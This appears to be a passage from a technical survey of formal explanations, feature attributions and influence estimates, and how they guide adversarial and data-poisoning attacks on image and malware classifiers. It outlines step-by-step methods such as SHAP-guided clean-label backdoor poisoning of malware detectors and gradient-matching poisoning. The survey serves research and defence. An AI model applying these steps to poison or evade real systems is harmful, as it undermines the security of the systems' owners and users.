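Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an example with five features, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. The classifier applies three rules in order:

1. If feature 1 and feature 2 both equal 1, answer "no".
2. Otherwise, if feature 3 is not 1, answer "yes".
3. Otherwise, answer "no".

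When every feature equals 1, the answer is "no". Fixing features 1 and 2 guarantees this answer by the opening rule. Fixing feature 3 also guarantees it, because the answer can't become "yes" unless feature 3 changes. The abductive explanations are therefore {1, 2} and {3}. Getting a "yes" requires changing feature 3 and also changing feature 1 or 2 so that the opening rule no longer applies, so the contrastive explanations are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Features 4 and 5 appear in none of these explanations.

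Each list determines the other through minimal hitting sets. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The minimal hitting sets of {1, 3} and {2, 3} are {3} and {1, 2}, whose minimal hitting sets are in turn {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

Ignatiev, Narodytska, Asher and Marques-Silva proved in 2020 that this always holds, building on a 1987 result by Reiter about diagnosing faulty systems. Suppose an abductive explanation X shared no features with some contrastive explanation Y. Then one could change the category by altering Y while holding X fixed, which contradicts the definition of X. Conversely, if a set shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, then no contrastive explanation lies entirely outside the set, so altering the features outside it can't change the category. Minimality carries over in both directions.

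An attacker who has one abductive explanation knows that any successful change must alter at least one of its features. With the complete list, the attacker can work out every minimal set of features whose alteration can succeed. The explanations don't give the new values for those features. In the example, the values are easy to guess because changing features 1 and 3 leaves only four combinations, all of which work, but ten pixels with 256 levels each have about 10²⁴ combinations.

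*Towards Formal XAI* (2022) uses the same relationship to reduce computation. If changing a single feature can alter the prediction, that feature belongs to every abductive explanation, so a program that finds it early doesn't need to test it again.

### Explanations within a perturbation bound

The definitions so far let free features take any value. In a photograph, pixels outside an abductive explanation could turn into anything, including part of another animal. To match the limits on an attack, Huang and Marques-Silva restrict both definitions to inputs within distance ε of the original.

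In their example, a model outputs 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. At the point (1, 1, 1) it outputs 1. With no bound on the changes, a large enough change to any one feature can alter the output, so the only abductive explanation is {1, 2, 3}. If the absolute changes can sum to at most 1, lowering x₁ to 0 still alters the output, but x₂ and x₃ can't rise far enough to do so. The set {1} is then the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one.

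With this condition, the features that an adversarial example changes always include a contrastive explanation, and every contrastive explanation has an adversarial example that changes only its features. Fixing the features in an abductive explanation rules out every adversarial example within the bound. If there are none, the abductive explanation is the empty set, because no features need fixing. The hitting-set duality also still holds.

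An attack tool can therefore compute explanations, provided that it is complete, meaning that it always finds an adversarial example if one exists. Huang and Marques-Silva's basic algorithm works as follows:

1. Fix every feature at its original value.
2. Free one feature and ask the tool whether an adversarial example now exists.
3. If it does, fix that feature again. If not, leave it free.
4. Repeat for each remaining feature. The features still fixed at the end are an abductive explanation.

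In the example, freeing x₁ yields an adversarial example at x₁ = 0, so x₁ stays fixed, while the other two features can be freed. The finished explanation is only a set of features. But if the tool reports the adversarial examples it finds during the computation, the person running it also gets actual attacks, which someone who sees only the explanation does not.

If the tool runs out of time on a query, the algorithm keeps that feature fixed. The final set still guarantees the prediction but may contain unnecessary features.

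### How far the guarantees reach

These guarantees concern one input. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that no classifier with continuous inputs and more than one category can be robust everywhere. On a line between two inputs in different categories, the prediction must switch somewhere, and at that point an arbitrarily small change alters it. A proof about one photograph remains valid however the model behaves at its decision boundary, so their further claim that certifying robustness is futile is too strong. Their argument does undermine any claim that tests on a sample of images certify the model as a whole.

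Computation is a tighter limit. Huang and Marques-Silva reported in 2023 that existing methods for unbounded abductive explanations could handle networks with about 20 ReLU units, the standard building block of these networks. By bounding the perturbation, they could handle networks with 300. They tested 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with only five inputs, so an explanation took five queries. They allowed up to 4,800 seconds per query, and explanations took longer with the larger of their two bounds. At one query per pixel, explaining a 784-pixel MNIST digit would take about 44 days if every query ran to that time limit.

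*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, November 2026) describes a method that produces both an altered input and a guarantee about the new prediction. The method first finds a contrastive explanation and an input that proves it, then computes which features must stay fixed for the new prediction to hold. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1, so it outputs 0 for the input (1, 0, 0). One of the paper's explanations is to change x₂ to 1 and keep x₁ at 1, which guarantees an output of 1 whatever x₃ is.

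They explained all 3,755 predictions they tried on small neural networks. Each explanation took 0.31 seconds on average, and 28 seconds at most, on a laptop. The average explanation changed about two features. After a step that improves the altered input, 22 per cent of features could take any value, although about 12 per cent of the explanations covered only a single point.

All the data was tabular, with 7 to 60 features, and the networks had 24 hidden units. These networks were smaller than the aircraft networks, so the short times don't show that the method can handle image classifiers. The guarantee is also more demanding, because the free features may take any value instead of staying close to the original.

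Size is therefore the main obstacle to using logical explanations of images for attack or defence. An attacker who wants only one adversarial image does not need them, because a gradient attack finds one without proving anything about the alternatives.

### Explanations in concepts

Browne and Swift suggest that counterfactuals for images would make sense if they referred to what the network's neurons respond to. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building" because a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the label would have been "car". An attacker could use this explanation without computing a gradient, by pasting a hubcap into the picture.

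The approach depends on neurons having a meaning that people can recognise. Browne and Swift cite one neuron that responds to golf balls, tennis balls, footballs and baseballs, but also one that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and others with no discernible meaning. In 2020 they judged that neurons with a clear meaning were exceptions.

Activation atlases, which Carter and colleagues introduced in 2019, do not rely on single neurons. An atlas collects the network's internal activations on many images, groups similar ones, and draws a picture of what each group represents. In the part of an atlas associated with great white sharks, one of these pictures resembled a baseball. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the image as a great white shark. This attack was mostly manual, because people had to read the atlas, guess that the resemblance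 mattered, choose the object and test it.

Mu and Andreas automated the description of neurons in 2020. Their method, compositional explanations, searches for the logical combination of labelled concepts that best matches where a neuron responds, such as "water or river, but not blue". They also used these descriptions to build copy-and-paste attacks that changed predictions in the expected way, but a person still had to turn a description into an altered image.

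In 2022 Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell also automated the search for the object. Their program first optimises artificial patches that cause a chosen error. It then finds natural images to which the network responds in a similar way, pastes them in and tests the result. Without human involvement, it found hundreds of weaknesses that people could easily describe. This method also moves away from using explanations to attack, because it starts with an adversarial patch and arrives at a describable concept afterwards.

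Like the beard on the blond man, a baseball beside a whale is an obvious and meaningful change that leaves the correct answer the same. It would exceed any small per-pixel bound, so these attacks suit someone who can place an object in front of a camera rather than someone who has to hide a change in an existing photograph.

| Explanation | What it contains | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual image | An altered image | The model's answer for that image only |
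| Contrastive | A set of features, without new values | Some change to them alters the prediction |
| Abductive | A set of features | While they stay fixed, no permitted change elsewhere alters the prediction |
| Counterfactual over a region | An altered input and the features to keep fixed | The new prediction for every input in the region |
| Concept-based | A description or picture of a concept | Nothing until someone makes an image and tests it |

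## From 2020: Feature rankings used to choose what to change

An attacker can use a ranking of features to choose which parts of an input to alter first. LIME and SHAP, the best-known ranking methods, need only the model's outputs in response to queries. From 2020, researchers used SHAP rankings to poison malware classifiers, and designers of image attacks began ranking a surrogate model's internal features to find those that other models probably share.

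### Scoring features by querying the model

LIME, which dates from 2016, usually explains a picture in four steps:

1. Divide the picture into patches.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Ask the model for its score on every copy.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each patch's coefficient is its importance.

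A positive coefficient means the score tends to be higher when the patch is visible than when it is grey. It gives little information about how the score would change if someone made the patch slightly brighter.

SHAP, from 2017, estimates Shapley values. Imagine adding the features to an empty input one at a time and recording how much the score changes when feature i joins. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

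φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S of the other features

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the size of S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The program either sets an absent feature to a reference value or averages over values from a sample of background data. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, for example, A comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third, and last in a third.

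Calculating SHAP values exactly requires the score for every subset of features. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, that is about 10²³⁶ subsets, so SHAP programs sample some of them. Some versions use gradients to save time when the model is a neural network.

### Two models with the same scores

Take a model with two pixels and the score f(a, b) = 2a + 4ab. The last term is an interaction, because the effect of each pixel depends on the other. Suppose both pixels equal 1 and the reference is black, so an absent pixel equals 0. The score is 0 with neither pixel present, 2 with only a, 0 with only b, and 6 with both. The Shapley values are

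φₐ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(6 − 0) = 4

φ_b = ½(0 − 0) + ½(6 − 2) = 2

The two values add up to 6, the difference between the image's score and the reference's. The pixels share the interaction's 4 points equally, so neither value equals the effect of removing that pixel. Blacking out a lowers the score by 6, and blacking out b lowers it by 4.

A second model, g(a, b) = f(a, b) + 12a(1 − a), has the same four scores and the same Shapley values, because the extra term is zero whenever a is 0 or 1. Suppose both models answer "fish" when the score is at least 5.5. Darkening a from 1 to 0.9 lowers f to 5.4 and changes its answer, but raises g to 6.48. An attacker who alters only a would have to darken it below about 0.43 to change g's answer. The ranking correctly puts a first in both models, but the attacker still has to find the new value of a by other means.

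Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method whose scores add up to the change in the model's output from the reference and treat non-interacting features separately. If the possible models include reasonably flexible neural networks, no rule based on such scores can guarantee a better-than-random guess about whether raising a feature raises the output. This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be useful for a particular model, and they are reliable for linear models. For changes too large for the plain gradient to predict, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model at the values of interest, which an attacker can also do.

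### Poisoning malware classifiers

The main example of a feature ranking guiding a poisoning attack comes from malware detection. Security companies train classifiers partly on files that the public submits and antivirus programs label. An attacker can therefore contribute training examples but can't choose their labels. Severi, Meyer and colleagues studied a clean-label backdoor for this setting in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020, presented at USENIX Security 2021). The trigger is a pattern of feature values, which the attacker adds to harmless files before training and to malware afterwards, so that the malware passes as harmless.

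Their method chooses features and values in separate steps. It first adds up SHAP scores over many files to find the features that most affect the classifier's decisions. It then selects values that already occur in real files, based on how common each value is and, in some versions, its SHAP scores. One strategy favours values about which the model has little evidence, so that a few poisoned files can influence it. Another copies combinations found in ordinary harmless files, which makes the pattern harder to notice.

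In the best case for the attacker, who altered 1 per cent of the training files and used 8 of the 2,351 features, the poisoned classifier recognised on average less than 3 per cent of the marked malware. A clean classifier had caught all of it. The poisoned classifier's accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. A neural network was harder to poison and needed a larger pattern. The attack was also weaker when it was limited to 17 features that an attacker could change in a working program. With that limit and SHAP scores obtained only through queries, the classifier still recognised about 45 per cent of the marked malware.

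Rankings also helped the defender. An outlier detector that examined all the features found only about 1 per cent of the poisoned files. When it examined just the 32 most important features, it found all 6,000 files poisoned with the conspicuous patterns, but only around 200 of those that imitated ordinary software.

The main experiments compare SHAP-based strategies with one another rather than with randomly chosen features, so they don't measure how much of the success came from the ranking.

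### What carries over to pixels

Attacks on images can also choose a feature separately from its value and use a surrogate to compute the scores. Adding up scores over a whole dataset is harder to apply to images. A feature in a malware dataset means the same thing in every file, but the pixel in row 40, column 60 may show fur in one photograph and sky in the next, so its total score over many photographs is a poor guide to its importance in any one of them.

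Image patterns are also sensitive to position. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that moving a trigger by two or three pixels in the test image cut a backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent. Software features don't have this problem because the program that extracts them always puts each one in the same place.

In the Android dataset that Severi and colleagues used, features are either present or absent, as in the CuckooTrace data, and the attacker could only add them. Choosing a feature therefore determined its new value. With images, the attacker must still choose a new value for each pixel selected from the ranking.

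Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, had to fill this gap when they applied SHAP to images at test time. Their attack uses the size of each pixel's SHAP score to choose which pixels to change and by how much. A separate rule sets the direction, making very bright pixels darker and very dark ones brighter. They based this rule on four datasets in which pixels of medium brightness had scores near zero. This pattern is expected for a linear model, because a pixel's SHAP score is its weight times its distance from the background average.

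The rule has a flaw, at least as printed. In that linear case, moving a pixel towards the average lowers the category's score if the pixel supports the category, but raises the score if the pixel counts against it. The paper's text therefore says that opposing pixels should move away from the average, but the formula moves both kinds towards it.

| Dataset | Errors, repeated fast gradient sign attack | Errors, SHAP attack |
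|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 52% | 73% |
| Cats and dogs | 98% | 89% |
| MNIST | 34% | 60% |
| Human faces | 69% | 98% |

Mollard and colleagues matched the strengths of the two attacks by eye, so the SHAP attack may have made larger changes. They attribute the gradient attack's failures to masked gradients, a problem that attackers can often avoid with a different loss. They didn't try their brightness rule on randomly chosen pixels, which would have shown what the SHAP scores added.

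### Attacking features that other models share

Attribution has been more useful for making adversarial images transfer from a surrogate to an unknown model. A plain attack tends to exploit quirks of the surrogate. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the repeated fast gradient sign attack on ResNet-50, changing each pixel by at most 16 levels. The resulting images fooled ResNet-50 99.6 per cent of the time, VGG-16 36.5 per cent and ViT, a transformer, 7.5 per cent. The usual baseline adds momentum, a running total of past gradients that steadies the steps, which raised the rates for VGG-16 and ViT to 57.9 and 14.5 per cent.

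Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, reasoned that different networks must all rely on some features of the object itself, such as a dog's face. Their attack, FIA, looks for these in a middle layer of the surrogate:

1. Make 30 copies of the image, each with a random 30 per cent of its pixels blacked out.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the correct category's score with respect to every feature in the chosen layer. Average the results to get a weight wⱼ for feature j. Features that matter only in some copies tend to cancel out.
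3. Use the momentum attack to change the pixels so as to minimise Σ wⱼhⱼ(x′), where hⱼ(x′) is the strength of feature j in the altered image.

The attack suppresses features with positive weights and strengthens those with negative weights. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it fooled Inception-v4 on 83.5 per cent of images, compared with 41.6 per cent for the momentum attack.

The neuron attribution-based attack, or NAA, comes from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*. It minimises

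Σ wⱼ [hⱼ(x′) − hⱼ(black image)]

where wⱼ is now the average gradient along the path from a black image to the original, as in Integrated Gradients. The black image's features are constants, so subtracting them doesn't affect the search. NAA and FIA therefore solve the same problem with different weights, one set averaged over dimmed copies of the image and the other over masked copies.

### Separating the ranking from the optimiser

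Zhang and colleagues used the same momentum optimiser for every attack, so their comparison is a good test of the weights. The table gives the share of images that fooled each target. NRDM and FDA are earlier attacks on internal features.

| Attack | How it treats the features | Inception-v3 to v4 | Inception-v4 to v3 | Inception-v3 to an adversarially trained v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Ignores them and attacks the output | 41.1% | 58.2% | 22.9% |
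| NRDM | Distorts all of them alike | 61.3% | 78.2% | 26.6% |
| FDA | Splits them into strong and weak | 42.9% | 84.8% | 19.3% |
| FIA | Weights from masked copies | 83.2% | 84.1% | 53.3% |
| NAA | Weights from dimmed copies | 85.0% | 86.0% | 61.5% |

In the first column, attacking internal features without ranking them accounts for about 20 points of the improvement, and FIA's weights add another 22. In the second column, FDA's crude split works as well as FIA's weights. Careful weights matter most against the adversarially trained model, where NRDM barely improves on the baseline.

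An ablation by Wang, Guo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared versions of their attack with no weights, with weights from the original image alone, and with weights averaged over masked copies of it. The averaged weights performed much better in every case, so a single raw gradient is a poor way to rank features for this purpose.

These weights rank the features, and their signs show whether to suppress or strengthen each one. They don't specify how to change the pixels, so the attack uses the surrogate to compute the gradient of the weighted sum with respect to the image at every step.

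Improving only the optimiser also helps a lot. Two standard additions, which randomly resize the image and spread each step over neighbouring pixels, raised the momentum attack's success from 41.6 to 70.5 per cent on Inception-v4. FIA with the same additions reached 87.8 per cent, just 4.3 points more than FIA alone. The benefits of the two kinds of improvement overlap heavily, probably because both stop the attack from relying on details specific to the surrogate.

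Both papers found that attacks transferred best between networks when they targeted middle layers. Early layers respond to simple patterns that have little effect on the answer, and late layers are too specific to one network.

### Integrated Gradients without the ranking

Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, replaced the gradient in the fast gradient sign method with Integrated Gradients:

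x′ = x − α · sign(IG(x))

where IG(x) explains the score of the correct category and α is the step size. They argue that this alters the features on which different networks depend. But the sign function discards the size of every score, and with it the ranking. With a black reference, what remains is the sign of the average gradient over dimmed copies of the image, except at fully black pixels, which score zero and don't move.

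The averaging improves transfer. Huang and Kong swapped it into an existing momentum attack with random resizing, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a cap of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average success on five other networks rose from 27.8 to 45.4 per cent, and a version that also added noise along the path reached 63.4 per cent. Each step used about 30 gradient calculations, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

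Integrated Gradients had the same sign as the ordinary gradient for 68 per cent of pixel values. The noisy version matched for only 58 per cent but transferred better, so closely matching the surrogate's own gradient is not what makes an attack transfer.

The 2026 benchmark includes two attacks whose results directly test whether using an explanation matters. One adds momentum to Integrated Gradients, while the other averages gradients over dimmed copies of the image and uses no explanation. With images crafted on ResNet-50, the first attack fooled VGG-16 on 69.0 per cent of images and ViT on 24.8 per cent. The second fooled them on 70.2 and 24.5 per cent.

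### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks have continued to refine the weights. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes an attack called SAFER that beat NAA by an average of 3.1 percentage points from Inception-v3. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues gives a wider view, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate throughout:

| Attack | Uses attribution? | VGG-16 | ViT |
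|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | No | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| FIA | Yes | 71.2% | 12.6% |
| NAA | Yes | 61.6% | 19.5% |
| BFA, a descendant of FIA | Yes | 94.1% | 52.7% |
| OPS, which averages over many random transformations | No | 98.8% | 90.6% |

FIA helped against VGG-16, a convolutional network like the surrogate, but did slightly worse than the baseline against the transformer. The features it ranks highly in ResNet-50 may not be the ones a transformer uses. BFA largely overcomes this by separating features specific to the surrogate from those that other models are likely to share, but OPS does far better on ViT without ranking any features.

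Attribution can also help explain why some surrogates work better than others. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial images made on adversarially trained surrogates transfer more widely than those made on ordinary ones. Its Integrated Gradients maps suggest this may be because adversarially trained models rely more on whole objects, while ordinary models rely more on local textures and background. The maps fit this explanation but don't test it, since the attack doesn't use them. If the explanation is right, a defence that protects each model separately could also make different models easier to attack together, because they would depend on similar features.

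## From 2020: Doubts about influence estimates, and attacks by gradient matching

When Koh and Liang altered training images of dogs and fish, they froze all but one layer of the network, which kept their influence estimates reliable. Two papers from 2020 studied networks in which every layer is trained, and their results seem hard to reconcile. One found that influence estimates often fail to predict what happens when a developer removes an image and retrains. The other used a simpler calculation of the same kind to poison networks trained from scratch on ImageNet.

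### Checking influence estimates by retraining

The obvious way to check an influence score is to remove the training image, retrain, and see whether the loss on the test image changes as predicted. Koh and Liang did this with a convolutional network of 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. This measure is 1 when two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 when they are unrelated.

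Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether such agreement extends to other networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of measurements from 150 flowers. Their networks were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so the usual approximations for inverting it could not explain any mismatch. They mostly reported rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, because people use influence functions mainly to find the most important examples.

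The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the training loss more bowl-shaped, and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, the researchers also had to add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal before they could invert it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, while the curvature of the loss increased. They suspected that the approximation behind the formula becomes inaccurate where the loss curves sharply.

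The next table gives their results for image classifiers trained with weight decay. Each number compares the predicted and actual effects of the 40 most influential training images on the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, Pearson | MNIST, rank | CIFAR-10, Pearson | CIFAR-10, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
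| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

The first row is for the same kind of network that Koh and Liang used, and it confirms their result. The estimates were generally worse for larger networks, but size was not the only factor. For a CIFAR-10 test image with a mid-range loss, ResNet-50's rank correlation was only 0.09. Weight decay did not reliably improve the estimates, since removing it raised ResNet-18's rank correlation on CIFAR-10 from 0.42 to 0.69. Even for the small network, the estimates were accurate only for the most influential training images.

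On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues tested two images on ResNet-50 and found correlations below 0.15 between the influence estimates and the results of retraining. But when they trained the original network for two more passes without removing any images, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of leaving out one of 1.2 million training images. The low correlations could therefore mean either that the estimates were wrong or that the retraining was too noisy to judge them.

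### Objections to the retraining test

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times from different random starting parameters. They found that neither width nor depth had a statistically significant effect on the rank correlation, and attributed the earlier trend to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

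However, their experiment differed from the original because they retrained only the last layer and calculated influence only for its parameters. Training only the last layer is a convex problem regardless of the network's depth, so this design may have hidden a real effect of depth.

They also objected to rank correlation as a measure, because it was about 0.85 in two of their experiments even though the estimates were close to the actual changes in one and far from them in the other. Their third objection was to a shortcut used in most of these studies. Retraining from scratch for every removed image is slow, so researchers continue training from the finished parameters instead. Basu and colleagues had found that the two procedures gave similar correlations. But when Epifano and colleagues tracked the test loss during this extra training, it settled smoothly on Iris and jumped around on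 MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left the minimum where the influence formula applies.

Larger networks also scored poorly in their tests. The researchers concluded that, because the tests are flawed, there is no evidence that influence functions explain models inaccurately. That is a fair reply to the claim that influence functions are fragile, but flawed tests provide no evidence of accuracy either, and anyone who relies on a ranking of training images needs evidence that it is accurate.

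### A different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that influence estimates often disagree with retraining and divide the disagreement into five parts:

1. **Starting point.** The formula describes a small move away from the finished parameters. A network that starts again from random parameters may end up in a different minimum.
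2. **Damping.** Adding a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal, which is often necessary before inverting it, is equivalent to penalising movement away from the finished parameters.
3. **Unfinished training.** Developers usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum. Some of the change after retraining comes from the extra training, whichever image is missing.
4. **Linear approximation.** The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
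5. **Approximate inversion.** In a large network, the program only estimates the effect of the inverse Hessian.

In their experiments, the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training caused most of the disagreement. Bae and colleagues argue that these are differences in the question, and that only the linear approximation and the approximate inversion are errors in the answer. They call the question that influence functions do answer the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. To remove a training example (x, y) from a network with final parameters θₛ, it chooses θ to minimise

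(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/n) L(θ, x, y) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term keeps the network's predictions on all the training data close to what they were. The second rewards a higher loss on the removed example, so the network partly unlearns it. The third keeps the parameters close to θₛ. The PBRF therefore shows how the trained network would change if it partly forgot one example but otherwise behaved much as before.

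Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the prediction for training example i has moved. If ℓ is the loss as a function of the prediction, p the new prediction and pₛ the old one, then

D = ℓ(p) − ℓ(pₛ) − ℓ′(pₛ)(p − pₛ)

For a squared loss ½(p − y)², this simplifies to ½(p − pₛ)², where the old prediction pₛ replaces the label y as the target. The finished parameters therefore minimise the first term even if the developer stopped training early, which removes the effect of unfinished training from the comparison.

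Bae and colleagues tested this on MNIST by removing training images at random. For a network with two hidden layers, influence estimates had a Pearson correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining from the finished parameters, and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20 the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Most randomly chosen images have little effect, so matching the results of retraining was probably harder here than in the earlier tests, which used the most influential images.

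They suggest that the PBRF suits many uses of influence functions, including finding mislabelled examples, which they tested, and poisoning. Whether it suits poisoning depends on how the victim trains the network. Briefly fine-tuning a published network is fairly close to what the PBRF describes, but the estimates matched the results of training from scratch worst. The linear approximation also became much less accurate when they removed more examples at once, and attacks on networks trained from scratch typically alter hundreds of images.

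### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, short for "tracing gradient descent influence". TracIn follows the loss on a test image through training and attributes each change in the loss to the training examples used at that step. It doesn't need an inverse Hessian or a model that has finished training.

Suppose one step of training uses only the example (x, y), with gradient g = ∇L(θ, x, y) and step size α. The parameters move by −αg. If v is the gradient of the test image's loss with respect to the parameters, that loss falls by about

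α v · g

For example, if v = (3, −1), g = (2, 1) and α = 0.01, the dot product is 5 and the loss falls by about 0.05. Learning the training example lowers the loss on the test image if the dot product is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative.

Adding up these amounts over every step that used the example gives its TracIn score. Recording every step is impractical, so the usual version uses a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

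TracIn ≈ Σ αₖ vₖ · gₖ, summed over the checkpoints k

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the ideal version assumes training by plain gradient descent on one example per step, which is unrealistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting AI models, adds that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

On a small MNIST network, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual change in test loss at each step. Those predictions were for whole batches, so the result does not measure the accuracy of scores for single images. In another test, they mislabelled a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked all the images by each one's influence on its own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images, while the same portion of the rankings from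 influence functions and another method contained less than half. This is good evidence that TracIn can flag suspicious data, which is easier than predicting the effect of removing one image.

TracIn can also estimate the effect that an image outside the training set would have had at each checkpoint. An attacker needs this kind of estimate for an altered image. Garima and colleagues mention in passing that someone might use the method to find changes to training data that harm predictions, but they did not try it.

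### Two optimisation problems, one inside the other

An attacker who wants a network to place a target image x\* in the wrong category t has to solve the nested problem that Mei and Zhu described. The outer search chooses changes δ₁, …, δ_P to P of the n training images, each within the perturbation bound:

minimise L(θ(δ), x\*, t)

The inner search is the victim's training on the altered data:

θ(δ) minimises (1/n) Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), where δᵢ = 0 for the unaltered images

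The outer quantity is the adversarial loss, which is low when the network confidently gives the attacker's answer. Solving the problem exactly for a deep network requires differentiating through the whole training run, which was impractical in 2020. Researchers later developed "metagradient" methods for this.

*MetaPoison* approximates the inner problem by simulating just two training steps and differentiating back through them to the pixels. An attack built on one surrogate worked only against that surrogate at that stage of training. The full method therefore uses 24 surrogates at different stages and regularly restarts them from new random parameters. With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 altered, it succeeded 40 to 90 per cent of the time against networks trained from scratch, depending on the network and the pair of categories. The older method of matching the target's features, which had worked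 well with frozen layers, never succeeded in the same test.

### Matching gradients

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found an approximation that needs much less computation. The attacker alters correctly labelled images of category t until their combined gradient resembles the gradient the target image would produce if it were labelled t. Training on the target with that label would teach the network the wrong answer, but the clean-label condition forbids adding it to the training set. The altered images can take its place because an image affects training only through its gradient.

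Let v = ∇L(θ, x\*, t) be the gradient for the target with the attacker's label, and let G be the sum of the gradients of the P altered images with their own labels. The attack minimises

1 − C, where C = (v · G) / (‖v‖ ‖G‖)

C is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The procedure is as follows:

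1. Take a network already trained on clean data, and keep its parameters θ fixed throughout.
2. Choose P training images from category t and add a small random change to each.
3. Randomly shift, crop and flip the images, as the victim probably will during training, and calculate 1 − C.
4. Compute how 1 − C changes with each pixel, move the pixels to reduce it, and pull any value that has gone too far back within the bound. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a total of 250 rounds.
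5. Run the whole search from eight random starting points and keep the altered images with the lowest 1 − C.

The cosine does not depend on the lengths of the gradients, which vary greatly during training. In a test on CIFAR-10, matching lengths as well as directions cut the success rate from 91 to 61 per cent, although it worked better on very narrow networks.

### Why ordinary training then serves the attacker

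The victim tries only to reduce the average training loss R. Each step moves the parameters by −α∇R, which changes the adversarial loss by about

−α ∇R · ∇L_adv

where L_adv is the adversarial loss. If the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees, the dot product is positive, and the step that reduces the training loss also reduces the adversarial loss. The altered images can tip the total gradient this way without dominating it.

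Geiping and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If K limits how quickly the gradient of the adversarial loss can change, a step reduces that loss whenever

αK < (cosine of the angle) × ‖∇L_adv‖ / ‖∇R‖

(The printed theorem has this ratio inverted, but its proof derives it as given here.) If the steps are small enough and the angle eventually stays clearly below 90 degrees, the gradient of the adversarial loss shrinks to zero.

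The theorem requires the gradients to be aligned at nearly every step, but the attack aligns them at only one set of parameters. Geiping and colleagues checked whether the alignment lasted by measuring it throughout the training of a ResNet-18. The average alignment stayed positive when the network trained on poisoned data. On clean data it was positive only early in training and then turned negative, so normal training pushed the network away from the attacker's answer. Even a gradient of zero doesn't guarantee that the target ends up in category t, so the evidence for the attack is mainly its measured success.

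### The objective as a TracIn score

Geiping and colleagues do not mention TracIn, but the connection follows from the two formulas. The derivation starts with the TracIn score of altered image i for the target, with the attacker's label t and a single checkpoint. If gᵢ is the gradient of the altered image, the score is α v · gᵢ. Adding up the scores of all P images gives

α v · g₁ + … + α v · g_P = α v · G

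Dividing by α‖v‖‖G‖ gives C:

C = (sum of the TracIn scores) / (α ‖v‖ ‖G‖)

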